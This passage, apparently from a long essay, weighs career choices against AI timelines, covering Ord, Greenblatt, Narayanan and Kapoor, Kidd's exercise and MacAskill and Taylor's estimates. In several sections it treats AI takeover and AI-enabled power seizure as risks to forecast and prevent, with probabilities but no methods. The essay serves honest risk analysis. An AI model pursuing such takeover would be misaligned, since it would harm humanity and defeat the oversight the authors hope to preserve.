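Junior people have the most to gain from extra time. The student would be 24 in 2028, but by 2035 would be 31 and old enough to run a research team or advise a minister. One reader found the essay heartening for this reason, and wrote that a student who threw away a career trying to stop AI would get only one chance and should make it count.

Some work also has to happen in order. Ord gives the example of a treaty to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Governments would first have to take the danger seriously, then work out how to check that other countries were complying. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union needed to prove that they were scrapping bombers. Someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks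 such ideas come only after long thought, and that many who now call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question.

A treaty would also be easier to sign if there were a safe alternative. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, is looking for a different way to build AI with stronger guarantees of safety. His project will probably come too late if AI companies automate their research next year, but if governments are ready to negotiate in 2034, it could let them promise the benefits of AI after a delay. Without it, they might have to choose between accepting the risk and giving up the benefits for good, and might then refuse to delay.

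Pessimists, too, may do better to work on late dates. In a common model of risk, each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Suppose a programme of work raises the odds by a tenth. That adds about half a percentage point if the chance of a good outcome is 5%, and about 2.4 points, or five times as much, if it is 50%. A pessimist who gives early arrival a 5% chance of going well and late arrival a 50% chance should therefore prefer to work on late arrival, unless early arrival is at least five times as likely. For an optimist who puts those chances at 80% and 98%, the same programme adds about 1.5 points on early dates and 0.2 on late ones.

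The choice also depends on what a person is trying to improve. MacAskill and Taylor distinguish between preventing AI from taking over and making the future better if it doesn't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. They think work to prevent takeover has most leverage if fully automated AI research is two to ten years away, and work to improve the future has most leverage if it is more than ten years away. Improving the future matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if automation comes later. They published the note as rough work and said they were less confident than usual in its conclusions.

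### The fear of being too late

Ord thinks many people avoid slow projects because they imagine how they would feel if they ran out of time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he pictured finishing a manuscript after three and a half years, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher was still typesetting it. He would regret it hugely. But the chance of feeling like "a chump", as he put it, is a poor reason to choose one plan over another, because the decision could still have been right given what he knew when he made it.

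People can also regret choosing a quick project. Suppose a book is worth 3 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early, while a quick project is worth 1 either way. If AI comes early, the person who chose the book ends up 1 worse off than with the quick project. If AI comes late, the person who chose the quick project ends up 2 worse off than with the book. The book is therefore the better choice even under minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose worst regret is smallest. It also has the higher expected value whenever the chance of early arrival is below two in three. The fear of being too late pushes people towards quick projects mainly because a book that comes out too late is easier to imagine than one that was never written.

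### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt's comment was the most upvoted reply to the essay on more than one forum. He accepted that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early dates. Like Delaney, he argued that early arrival is more neglected, more predictable and more dangerous, and he added that people reason better about concrete, near-term situations. He also expected work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI came late, while work aimed at late dates would be less useful if AI came early.

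Ord agreed with most of this, and said he had perhaps focused too much on the chance of a project being too late. He replied that the points apply to some people much more than others. A theorist working on AI safety may well do better by planning for the near future. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 has good reason to pursue it, and someone who has already spent a year on a slow path and is doing unusually well has good reason to continue. Ord thought Greenblatt himself was right to stay in his present work.

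They also mean different things by "early". Greenblatt's 50% is for fully automating AI research, while Ord's 20% is for AI that has begun to transform the world, and there could be years between the two. A book on AI policy might still be useful in that gap, while governments were deciding how to respond, but a plan to train human researchers would lose much of its value as soon as AI could do their jobs. People can therefore accept both forecasts and use whichever one fits each plan.

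Greenblatt's claim about transfer is the most doubtful part of his case. It holds for much technical research, and MacAskill and Taylor agree that work aimed at early dates builds a research community that could turn to other problems later. But some plans for early dates can do harm if AI arrives late. One reader pointed out that AI companies justify advancing the technology by saying it is coming soon anyway, so they should be in the lead. If it was not coming soon, they have helped to bring it closer.

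## The case for changing little

Ord and Greenblatt disagree about which dates to plan for, but both think the prospect of transformative AI should change people's plans. Other writers think most people should study, work and save much as they would have anyway. Some of them expect AI to change the world over decades. Others expect the change so soon that nothing an ordinary person starts now could matter.

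### Why capable AI might spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did. But they think it will take decades, because a more capable model has little effect until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt.

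Adaptation is the slowest stage in the spread of a new technology. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric power gained little at first, and electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

In medicine and other risky fields, safety concerns slow adoption further. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been detecting diagnoses that doctors had made.

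Narayanan and Kapoor also think user counts exaggerate adoption. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that almost a year after ChatGPT's more powerful "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat software as the main test because programmers have adopted AI quickly and face few regulations. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that AI agents led to an eightfold increase in the lines of code written but only 30% more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can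 take responsibility for. AI has sped up the writing, but people still do most of the deciding and delivering.

They expect these limits to hold even if AI learns to improve itself. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of new medicines. Their clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and a better model doesn't make patients respond to a drug any faster.

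The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both that AI spreads slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. Its argument is strongest for the AI industry itself, because a company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that adoption there has been quick. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the outside world still has to adapt, even if research speeds up. This is a good answer about jobs and economic growth, but a weaker one about the danger from a system that a company builds and runs internally.

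### What the slow view implies for individuals

Narayanan's keynote described two responses to AI. People who expect it to replace their work within a few years may try to build wealth before their skills lose value. Narayanan expects AI mostly to amplify what people can do, and so thinks this is the best time to build skills, especially those that complement AI. Anyone who pursues money instead because they expect to be replaced, and turns out to be wrong, will have lost some of the best years for learning.

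Narayanan expects jobs to become radically different. He spends about ten hours a week learning new tools and subjects, and tries to master a task before using AI for it. But his view doesn't call for planning over a shorter period. A student who accepts it can still take a five-year PhD if it suits them, and judge it by the usual standards.

The anonymous essay *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) offers a similar rule from a less sceptical starting point. It argues that every recommendation should be worth following even if nothing transformative happens for fifteen years. Learning to judge when AI output is wrong easily meets this standard. Leaving a secure job for a post with one year's funding may not, even though that post might do the most good if transformative AI came early. The rule protects the person following it, so someone whose main aim is to reduce AI risk may reasonably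 take more career risk than it allows.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an economic case and a safety case, and they say that readers can consistently accept one and doubt the other. The hospital finance director therefore has to judge them separately. The economic case is that AI will spread slowly, which gives the director a reason to expect that hospitals will need experienced managers for many years. The safety case is that people can keep AI under control through monitoring, limited access and similar engineering, without first solving alignment. Only the safety case gives the director a reason to think that work on AI risk is less urgent than it seems.

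Both cases have an exception. Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In the guide, he and Kapoor wrote that they were more likely to be wrong if that happened, and that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong. They have never estimated the probability of such a discontinuity. A reader can therefore find their account of electricity and software convincing, give a discontinuity a 20% chance, and hedge much as Ord recommends.

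### The argument from expert forecasts

Another reason some members of the Effective Altruism Forum doubt short timelines is that most experts don't share them. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (January 2025), Vasco Grilo publicised Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of a large survey of AI researchers. According to Adamczewski, the median expert saw a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Another post, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…*, predicted that many effective altruists would regret trusting a minority of experts over the majority.

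The survey is weaker evidence than these dates suggest. A quarter of the experts put the probability of automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%, so the median comes from a group that disagreed widely. The latest responses are also from 2023, and between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years earlier. Todd, replying to a critic of *The case for AGI by 2030*, pointed out that the survey also gave a 25% chance of AI that could do all tasks by 2032. The results differ so much partly because researchers gave far later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, and Adamczewski combined the two questions.

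Grilo also offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligent AI, as the forecasting site Metaculus defines it, would not arrive by the end of 2028. He suspected that people turned the bet down because they didn't really believe in short timelines. A commenter, Pivocajs, suggested instead that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone had nothing to gain from the bet, since they would either lose $10,000 or be dead by the time they won.

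Grilo replied that a later deadline could make up for some of this. If the believer had a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid after winning, the expected gain would be 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8% of the stake. Such a bet would suit someone who thinks superintelligence would probably leave them alive and able to collect. A pessimist would need the money in advance, and Grilo had already made one bet of that kind. Few people want to stake $10,000 with a stranger on any question, so the refusals are weak evidence about their beliefs.

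### How the sceptical claims look in late 2026

Several claims about what AI can't do have turned out to be wrong, some within months. In the July keynote, Narayanan said language models seemed to be "nowhere close" to the Eureka moments in which scientists find surprising connections between unrelated ideas. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with Anthropic's model Claude.

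Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes guiding the work to a promising starting point, after which Claude went far ahead of him. One of Claude's suggestions was to adapt an idea from an easier version of the problem to the whole numbers, where mathematicians had struggled to find an equivalent. That is very close to the kind of connection Narayanan had in mind. He had called his views on AI creativity hypotheses in need of testing, and this example is strong evidence against this one.

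Expert forecasts of the proof were too late as well. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested in October that a solution couldn't be expected before 2050. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. This one case should make people less willing to rely on the 2103 date, though it can't show that every expert forecast is too late.

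Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 statement that the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI also looks much too strong after METR's work at Anthropic, although people still direct the research there. The narrower claim in the title of their two August 2026 case studies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, has held up better. METR also found in its November tests that models were weak on work that needs judgement.

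The Swedish researcher Olle Häggström describes a colleague who, within a week of the proof, argued that AI still wasn't creative because it had never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Someone who decides to change little because AI can't do some particular thing should write that thing down and reconsider when AI does it.

The claim about adoption is much better supported. Only a quarter of US businesses used AI in late 2026, according to the Census Bureau. In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing even as models improved quickly. The survey doesn't measure how large the effects are, so those companies could be gaining much more than before. Competition may also pass some of the benefit to customers before it reaches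 profits.

A post by Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, contains an unintended argument for the slow view. Wang wrote, as the Hindustan Times reported in November, that AI had passed the raw intellectual demands of everyday engineering and business by late 2024, and that a lack of knowledge and context, along with practical constraints, held it back elsewhere. If so, AI has been intelligent enough for this work for two years, yet most companies' profits have not changed. Wang still thinks AI will soon automate AI research and speed up many other fields, because he expects the next gains to come from AI improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think the practical constraints would remain.

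In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because it is about impact, not capability. That is consistent, but it is also a weakness, because if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't count against their view, it is harder to know what would. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Wishful thinking may explain some of its popularity, but critics still have to answer the adoption figures on their merits.

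### The view that it is too late to contribute

The other group accepts short timelines and concludes that there's no point in changing career because of them. The most careful version of this argument is in *Thoughts on the eve of AGI* (2025), by someone starting a career in AI. The essay draws on a report by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, to argue that the field isn't short of junior people. Its writer wouldn't expect to meaningfully reduce the chance of failure even by becoming an excellent research engineer within a year.

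In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a software engineer called danielechlin wrote that with three years left, the real plan is "to hike the Patagonia or something", but that people find this too radical and go back to choosing between jobs. danielechlin added that people early in their careers should probably assume that AGI won't happen.

There is a sound argument behind that advice. Suppose nothing the student does can affect the outcome if AI arrives early. That outcome is then the same whichever offer the student accepts, so the student should choose the one that is better if AI arrives late. This holds whether the chance of early arrival is 10% or 90%.

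The argument leaves out the years before AI arrives, which may be more enjoyable under one plan than another. With only three years left, hiking could easily be better than writing a thesis. *Dying with Whimsy* takes this further and tells readers to spend money, take the trip they have been putting off and make the next few years their best. People who already like their lives have less to change. A university teacher who replied to *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines* loved teaching and family life and would carry on however little time was left. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* ends with the same intention, "because normal is more than enough for me."

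This is a good reason to keep a life one enjoys, but a less convincing reason to do nothing about AI. The argument for doing nothing depends on a person's effect being zero, and *Thoughts on the eve of AGI* shows only that it would be small. Suppose 10,000 people working on AI risk together cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The average contribution would be one in a million, or about 8,000 lives in expectation. A newcomer might contribute a tenth of that, or nothing if training them took up a better researcher's time. But a tenth would still be 800 lives, far more than most careers save.

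The argument also applies better to junior engineers than to other people. danielechlin thought that anyone defending AI work on a three-year timeline should explain how quickly a new recruit could become senior. The hospital finance director is already senior, and could run a small organisation's accounts from the first month. *Thoughts on the eve of AGI* itself accepts that one more researcher could become far more valuable while AI is taking over most work, and leaves the question open.

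People who gave up early have also had more time than they expected. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, written when 2027 was three years away, collects advice from workshops with about 50 people on how to act in that time. Its forecast then moved to a later date, but an edit of 17 November 2026 returned the median to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Anyone who read the original post and decided that three years was too short has now gone about two years without acting.

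### Slow adoption or delayed transformation

Low adoption in 2026 is what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but people with short timelines would also expect it shortly before a sudden change. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* suggests signs to look for over 18 to 24 months that would help predict when transformative AI will arrive. One would be a model finishing a software project of several weeks in unfamiliar code, with people correcting fewer than 5% of its steps. Another, which would suggest a later arrival, would be agents making no progress on real work for a year or more at several companies. Because these are signs of what AI can do, they wouldn't settle whether the rest of the economy could absorb it quickly.

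A better test is whether output rises when models improve. Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of software engineers' work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, a team could produce at most 1.5 times as much, because two thirds of the work would remain. The 30% rise in releases is below that limit. If models are far more capable in 2029 and developers still release less than 1.5 times as much as they did before AI agents, then people and organisations are the constraint, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. If releases per developer have doubled or tripled, and they have not become smaller or failed more often, AI must be doing much of the deciding, testing and maintenance too. Weak models would then have caused the delay in adoption, and adoption in other office work could follow quickly.

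The change may appear first at AI companies. The roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is already above 1.5, although AI research divides into tasks differently from ordinary software work. If METR repeats the study in 2027 or 2028 and finds a speed-up still near two despite much better models, the slow view will have passed its hardest test. A speed-up of four or five would mean that the bottlenecks are easing where that matters most for short timelines.

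## Does work count for more if transformative AI comes early?

The student has to answer two offers long before METR can repeat its study at Anthropic. Most people choosing a career also have to compare plans without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Ord, Greenblatt and even the people who think it is too late to help could accept one way of doing this, which is to multiply the probability of each possible arrival date by the plan's leverage if AI arrives then, and add up the results.

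Ord followed this rule when he estimated that a new book would keep 80% of its value, assuming no leverage if AI arrives within five years and full leverage if it arrives later. Greenblatt puts more probability on early dates and thinks work counts for more then. People who would rather go hiking give every plan zero leverage at early dates, which removes those dates from the comparison. They disagree about the numbers in the sum, and Delaney points out that people have given far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

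### Kidd's exercise

Ryan Kidd of MATS turned the rule into an exercise for newcomers in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). Kidd had seen many people come to believe in short timelines and drop everything for research that could pay off only if AI came soon. Many of them didn't have enough experience to add much in that time. Instead of telling them what to do, he sometimes asked them to:

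1. write down their credences, or personal probabilities, for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042
2. write down the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date
3. estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe
4. multiply each estimate by the credence for its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest score, and the squiggle in the title means "roughly".

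Taken literally, the exercise counts each plan's value only if AI arrives on the date the plan was designed for. A plan made for 2032 may also do a lot of good if AI arrives in 2042, and a plan made for 2027 may do a little. Kidd allowed for this by suggesting that people blend their three plans, but scoring every plan at every date is safer, and takes nine numbers instead of three.

He also warned that people may adjust their credences to justify a plan they already like. He said they should expect to change their minds, but not in a direction they can predict, because anyone who expects to have shorter timelines next year has reason to shorten them today. A commenter warned against counting only what a person would achieve alone, since explaining why a project failed might save a hundred other groups from repeating it.

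Another commenter, who thought AGI would probably arrive within five years, complained that Kidd's dates would lead people who shared that view to be no help at all, and proposed 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. Kidd replied that anyone could choose other years. His dates have held up fairly well, but someone doing the exercise today should take "2027" to mean the next year or two.

### An invented example

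Suppose the student scores both offers at three dates. All the figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 30% | 40% | 30% | |
| Start work now | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Train first | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.8 |

"Early" means before the training would be finished. The scores for starting now fall over time because other people join the field. Training first scores nothing at the early date but much more afterwards, for a total of 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8. On these figures the student should take the PhD, even though a 30% chance of early arrival is substantial.

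If the student keeps the other two credences in the same 4-to-3 ratio, starting work now becomes the better choice once the credence in the early date passes about 42%. With the scores in the table unchanged, the student should train if they accept Ord's 20% for the next five years, and start work if they accept Greenblatt's 50%.

Half a PhD may be worth more than zero at the early date. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a very incomplete line of research can be useful early, because people could give it to the first capable AI researchers to continue. If half a PhD is worth 1 at the early date, the total for training rises to 4.1, and starting now comes out ahead only if the credence in the early date is above about 49%. The argument applies to a student whose thesis lays out a new approach to AI safety, but not to training that the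 student hasn't written down. It also assumes that people can still direct those AI researchers and trust their work.

Some people will dislike the winning plan because it might achieve nothing. Kidd suggested that they choose a plan that does some good at all three dates. Here that would mean starting now, which scores 0.8 lower than training first, a loss of about a fifth. A commenter raised a related problem with near-ties. Suppose someone would have eight times as much impact if AI came late, but thought early arrival seven times as likely. The rule narrowly favours planning for late arrival, so they would spend years preparing for a world they didn't expect to see. A plan that someone will abandon is worth less than its score, so motivation is a reasonable way to break a tie this close.

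### Plans that teach the planner something

The best objection in the comments on Kidd's post is to its second step. A person who is certain of the date has no reason to look for evidence about it, so none of the three plans will include a way to test the forecast or to find out whether the person would be any good at the work. Kidd advised people to revisit their plans often, but that helps little if following the plan hasn't taught them anything.

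Finding out more before choosing can be worth more than picking the better offer. Suppose the student in the example is equally likely to be a strong researcher or a weak one. For a strong researcher, training first is worth 9 at the middle date and 11 at the late date. For a weak one, it is worth 1 at either date, so the averages are still 5 and 6. A strong researcher should train, for a total of 6.9, and a weak one should start now, for a total of 3.0. If a summer internship could reveal which the student was, the average result would be nearly 5, compared with 3.8 for training without finding out. That gain of about 1.2 is bigger than the gap between the two offers. Another commenter gave similar advice without the arithmetic, recommending that people try research before committing to a PhD, which can be lonely and unproductive.

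One researcher in the thread used a rule from a puzzle to estimate how long to keep exploring. In the puzzle, you try to choose the best of a series of candidates who appear one at a time, and the rule is to look at the first 37% without choosing, then take the next one who beats them all. With a median timeline of 15 years, that allowed five or six years of exploring. Counting four years of earlier work left only about three more, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. The rule assumes that nobody can go back to a candidate they have passed over, which is often false of careers.

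People can also score a sequence of steps, as a commenter proposed: prepare for the early period first, then choose again if AI hasn't arrived. Suppose the student could start work now and still train later, losing some years, for scores of 4, 4 and 5. The total would be 4.3, higher than both original plans. If the university won't take the student later, the total falls back to 3.0. Starting now is therefore better only if the student has more than about a 62% chance of getting another place. So before thinking further about forecasts, the student should ask the university whether it would hold the place for two years.

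### Fewer people, bigger share

The scores in the table fall over time for someone who starts now, which needs a justification. In his 2020 post *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo asked whether he should be systematically more inclined to act as if timelines were short, since fewer people would then be working on AI safety. He and his colleagues were very unsure how the considerations balanced.

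Five years earlier, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had put this argument in mathematical form in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). The paper considers a problem so poorly understood that its difficulty could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. The chance of solving such a problem rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so going from 100 researcher-years to 200 adds as much to the chance as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra year does ten times as much good if the total will be 100 rather than 1,000, and the total will be smaller if AI comes soon.

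He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The value of early work relative to late work is the product of three ratios:

(probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of today's work to early ÷ relevance to late) × (total work done by late ÷ total work done by early)

The middle ratio allows for what Cotton-Barratt calls nearsightedness, meaning that people can see more clearly what would help with a nearby problem. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

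That calculation assumes that extra work now doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and the field keeps growing exponentially. An effort that makes the field 1% bigger today then keeps it 1% bigger until AI arrives, and with logarithmic returns that 1% is worth the same whenever that happens. The comparison therefore depends only on the probabilities and on how much work each problem has already received. His colleagues' median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival. Work aimed at early arrival is then worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work aimed at late arrival, which makes the latter about one and a half times as valuable.

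He expected the truth to lie between the two results, and wrote that a very good opportunity aimed at one period would often be better than a typical one aimed at the other. The inputs were very rough, with estimates of total work alone ranging from 1.4 to 30. Using the lowest estimate for every ratio in the direct calculation would make early work worth about a tenth as much as late work, while using the highest would make it worth 150 times as much.

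Cotton-Barratt's main suggestion, that people were probably neglecting early arrival, has held up well since 2015. His colleagues' median estimate implied about an 18% chance of AI by 2035, assuming it came within 70 years. Ord, whose forecast is long by current standards, now gives roughly 40% by 2036. Cotton-Barratt thought fear of looking silly kept people away from such work, because unlikely events usually don't happen, and preparing for them then looks like a waste.

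*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, or growth of about 40% a year. If that continued, the total work done by the end of 2035 would be about ten times the total done by the end of 2028. At 20% a year, it would be about three and a half times. A year of direct work that helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2028 would then be worth 3.5 to 10 times as much as a year of work that helps only if it arrives in 2035, before multiplying by the probability of each scenario. But much research helps at both dates.

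A commenter on Kidd's post made the same argument in 2023, saying that one researcher in a field of 300 seemed more useful than one in a field of 1,500. Technical research grew from 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while policy and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500, so the hospital finance director would have been a much rarer recruit in 2022.

If AI systems do most of the safety research in the last year before transformative AI arrives, that year may contain more work than all the years before it, whether arrival is early or late. The ratio of total work between the two cases would then be closer to one, and working on early dates would have less of an advantage.

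### Counting neglectedness once

Adding up the scores can count the same advantage twice. Delaney's advice to plan for the date with a 30% chance is a shortcut that already accounts for the extra leverage of early dates. He calls it very simplistic and agrees that, in theory, people should weigh the impact of their actions at all dates. A student who gives "start now" a high score for early dates because few people would be working then, and who also moves the forecast forward to the 30% date, counts neglectedness twice.

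tlevin keeps the steps apart in the example of the master's degree. He begins with when the important decisions about AI will be made, which needn't be when transformative AI arrives. Some may already be behind us, and others will come after the technology exists, when people decide how to use it. Greenblatt's rough estimate put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. tlevin then weights work before 2029 by three and work after 2036 by a third, which changes the shares to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

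Before that weighting, the degree narrowly wins. Someone who goes straight into a job can influence the first three periods, worth 60% of the total. Someone who studies until the end of 2028 misses the first period, worth 15%, but is 40% more effective in the next two, worth 45%, which gives 1.4 × 45% = 63%. Tripling the weight of the first period raises the job's total to 90 and leaves the degree's at 63.

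The job is the better choice if work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the eight years after, so the threefold weight could be much too high without changing the answer. But tlevin assumed that the degree would stop mattering after 2036. If its benefit lasted for a whole career and later work counted in full, the weight would have to be above about 2.3 for the job to be better, and the conclusion would be much less secure.

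### What success is worth at each date

Preventing an AI takeover in 2027 may not achieve the same thing as preventing one in 2045, because the futures saved could differ. A January 2026 Forethought note by MacAskill and Taylor is the most detailed attempt to account for this. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research (the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045) without considering how likely each one is.

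MacAskill and Taylor put a value on each of their two kinds of work:

- The value of preventing takeover is the reduction in takeover risk, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- The value of improving the future is the improvement in a future without takeover, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

Success in preventing either AI takeover or dictatorship is worth more if other people solve the other problem. Saving humanity from AI is worth less if a dictator then controls the world, and a plan to prevent dictatorship is worth nothing if AI takes over.

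They measured how good the future would be without a takeover by the chance of reaching something close to the best possible future. They thought this would need four things to go right in the next century or so. Each of them separately guessed the chance of each condition being met, assuming the earlier ones had been.

| Condition | Estimates by | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | Taylor | 76% | 80% | 75% |
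| | MacAskill | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great war | Taylor | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| | MacAskill | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | Taylor | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| | MacAskill | 16% | 19.5% | 14% |
| People reflect well and can strike bargains between their values | Taylor | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| | MacAskill | 34.5% | 42% | 40% |
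| Value of the future without takeover | Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| | MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill is about five times as pessimistic as Taylor about 2027, but they mostly agree on the differences between dates, which are all that matter for choosing a date. On Taylor's figures, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if transformative AI comes in 2035 as it is if it comes in 2027, and on MacAskill's it is worth 1.54 times as much. The 2035 future is worth 1.93 times as much as the 2045 one on Taylor's figures, and 1.58 times as much on MacAskill's.

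Early arrival does worse mainly because AI would improve so quickly that a few people could seize power before institutions reacted. Taylor put the chance of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027 and 7% for 2045. Late arrival does worse because China would be more likely to lead, and both of them think extreme concentration of power would be about 50% likely if it did.

The ratios measure how much more a person must achieve at one date to make up for the better future at another. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. They should prefer the 2045 scenario to 2035 only if they could cut it by at least 1.6 to 1.9 points.

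These thresholds assume that the dates are equally likely. If someone thought arrival around 2035 was twice as likely as arrival around 2027, to use invented probabilities, the risk reduction for 2027 would have to be 2.6 to 3.1 times as large as for 2035. The range of 3.5 to 10 from the growth of the field would still be enough, but only for people who can do useful work straight away.

### How much weight the ratios can bear

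MacAskill and Taylor had expected that a later arrival of AI would lead to a better future, because an early one seemed chaotic, but thinking about China changed their minds. They warned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily lead them to rate the earliest future highest. They cared more about the general idea that the value of success depends on when AI arrives than about any of their numbers.

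Their caution is justified, because Taylor described her figures for three of the four conditions as guesses she couldn't fully explain, and MacAskill was especially unsure about reflection and bargaining. Without the reflection and bargaining row, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 falls to about 1.2 on Taylor's figures and 1.3 on MacAskill's. The arithmetic also seems to contain a mistake, since multiplying Taylor's four chances for 2045 gives about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it would lower the ratio from 1.93 to about 1.75.

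The low value of late futures depends heavily on the assumption that China will gain ground. Taylor gave China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage if AI came in 2027 and a 50% chance if it came in 2045. If that chance stayed at 10%, her other assumptions would put the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power at around 90% in 2045, not 75%. China might gain ground because it may make its own advanced chips by then and may be better at building factories quickly. Both are plausible, but it is hard to predict twenty years ahead which country will lead an industry.

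MacAskill and Taylor also assume that AI would improve more slowly if it arrived later. They argue that AI could improve itself fastest through better software, and that if this worked well, AI would probably arrive early. But AI could also improve quickly after arriving late. If researchers were stuck for 15 years because they lacked one idea, companies would have built up huge amounts of computing power in the meantime, and progress could be very fast once someone found the idea. Institutions would then get little of the extra warning that MacAskill and Taylor expect from a late arrival.

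### Direct workers and funders

On preventing AI takeover, MacAskill and Taylor thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately probably met the higher threshold for 2027 and should focus on early dates. They advised funders, whose money would be hard to spend well before 2027, to plan for dates closer to 2035. The extra time would let funders build organisations up gradually. If progress were also slower, there might be a long period when AI could do human-level safety research under human control. Every copy of such a system would be equally skilled and available at once, so spending could grow much faster than when organisations have to hire people. Whether individual donors should save for that period is a separate question, and saving has its own drawbacks.

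They tentatively recommended that work on improving the future, which an AI takeover would waste, focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives around 2045. They couldn't tell whether a later arrival would make the improvements easier or harder. People would understand the problems better by then, since researchers have studied some of them in depth for only a few years. But those who now worry about AI often work at or with the leading AI companies, and would lose much of that access if governments or Chinese companies took over AI development.

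Here too, the case for late dates is stronger for pessimists. In the earlier example, the pessimist puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 5% if AI comes early and 50% if it comes late, so the same improvement is worth ten times as much at the late date. The optimist puts those chances at 80% and 98%, so the improvement is worth only about 1.2 times as much, and a small loss of influence would cancel the advantage.

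When MacAskill and Taylor's note came out in January 2026, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, and it is now about one year away. They thought work to prevent takeover had most leverage two to ten years before full automation, so a 2027 scenario now falls outside that range. Someone who needs four months to find a job and three to settle in would have about five months of useful work before the end of 2027.

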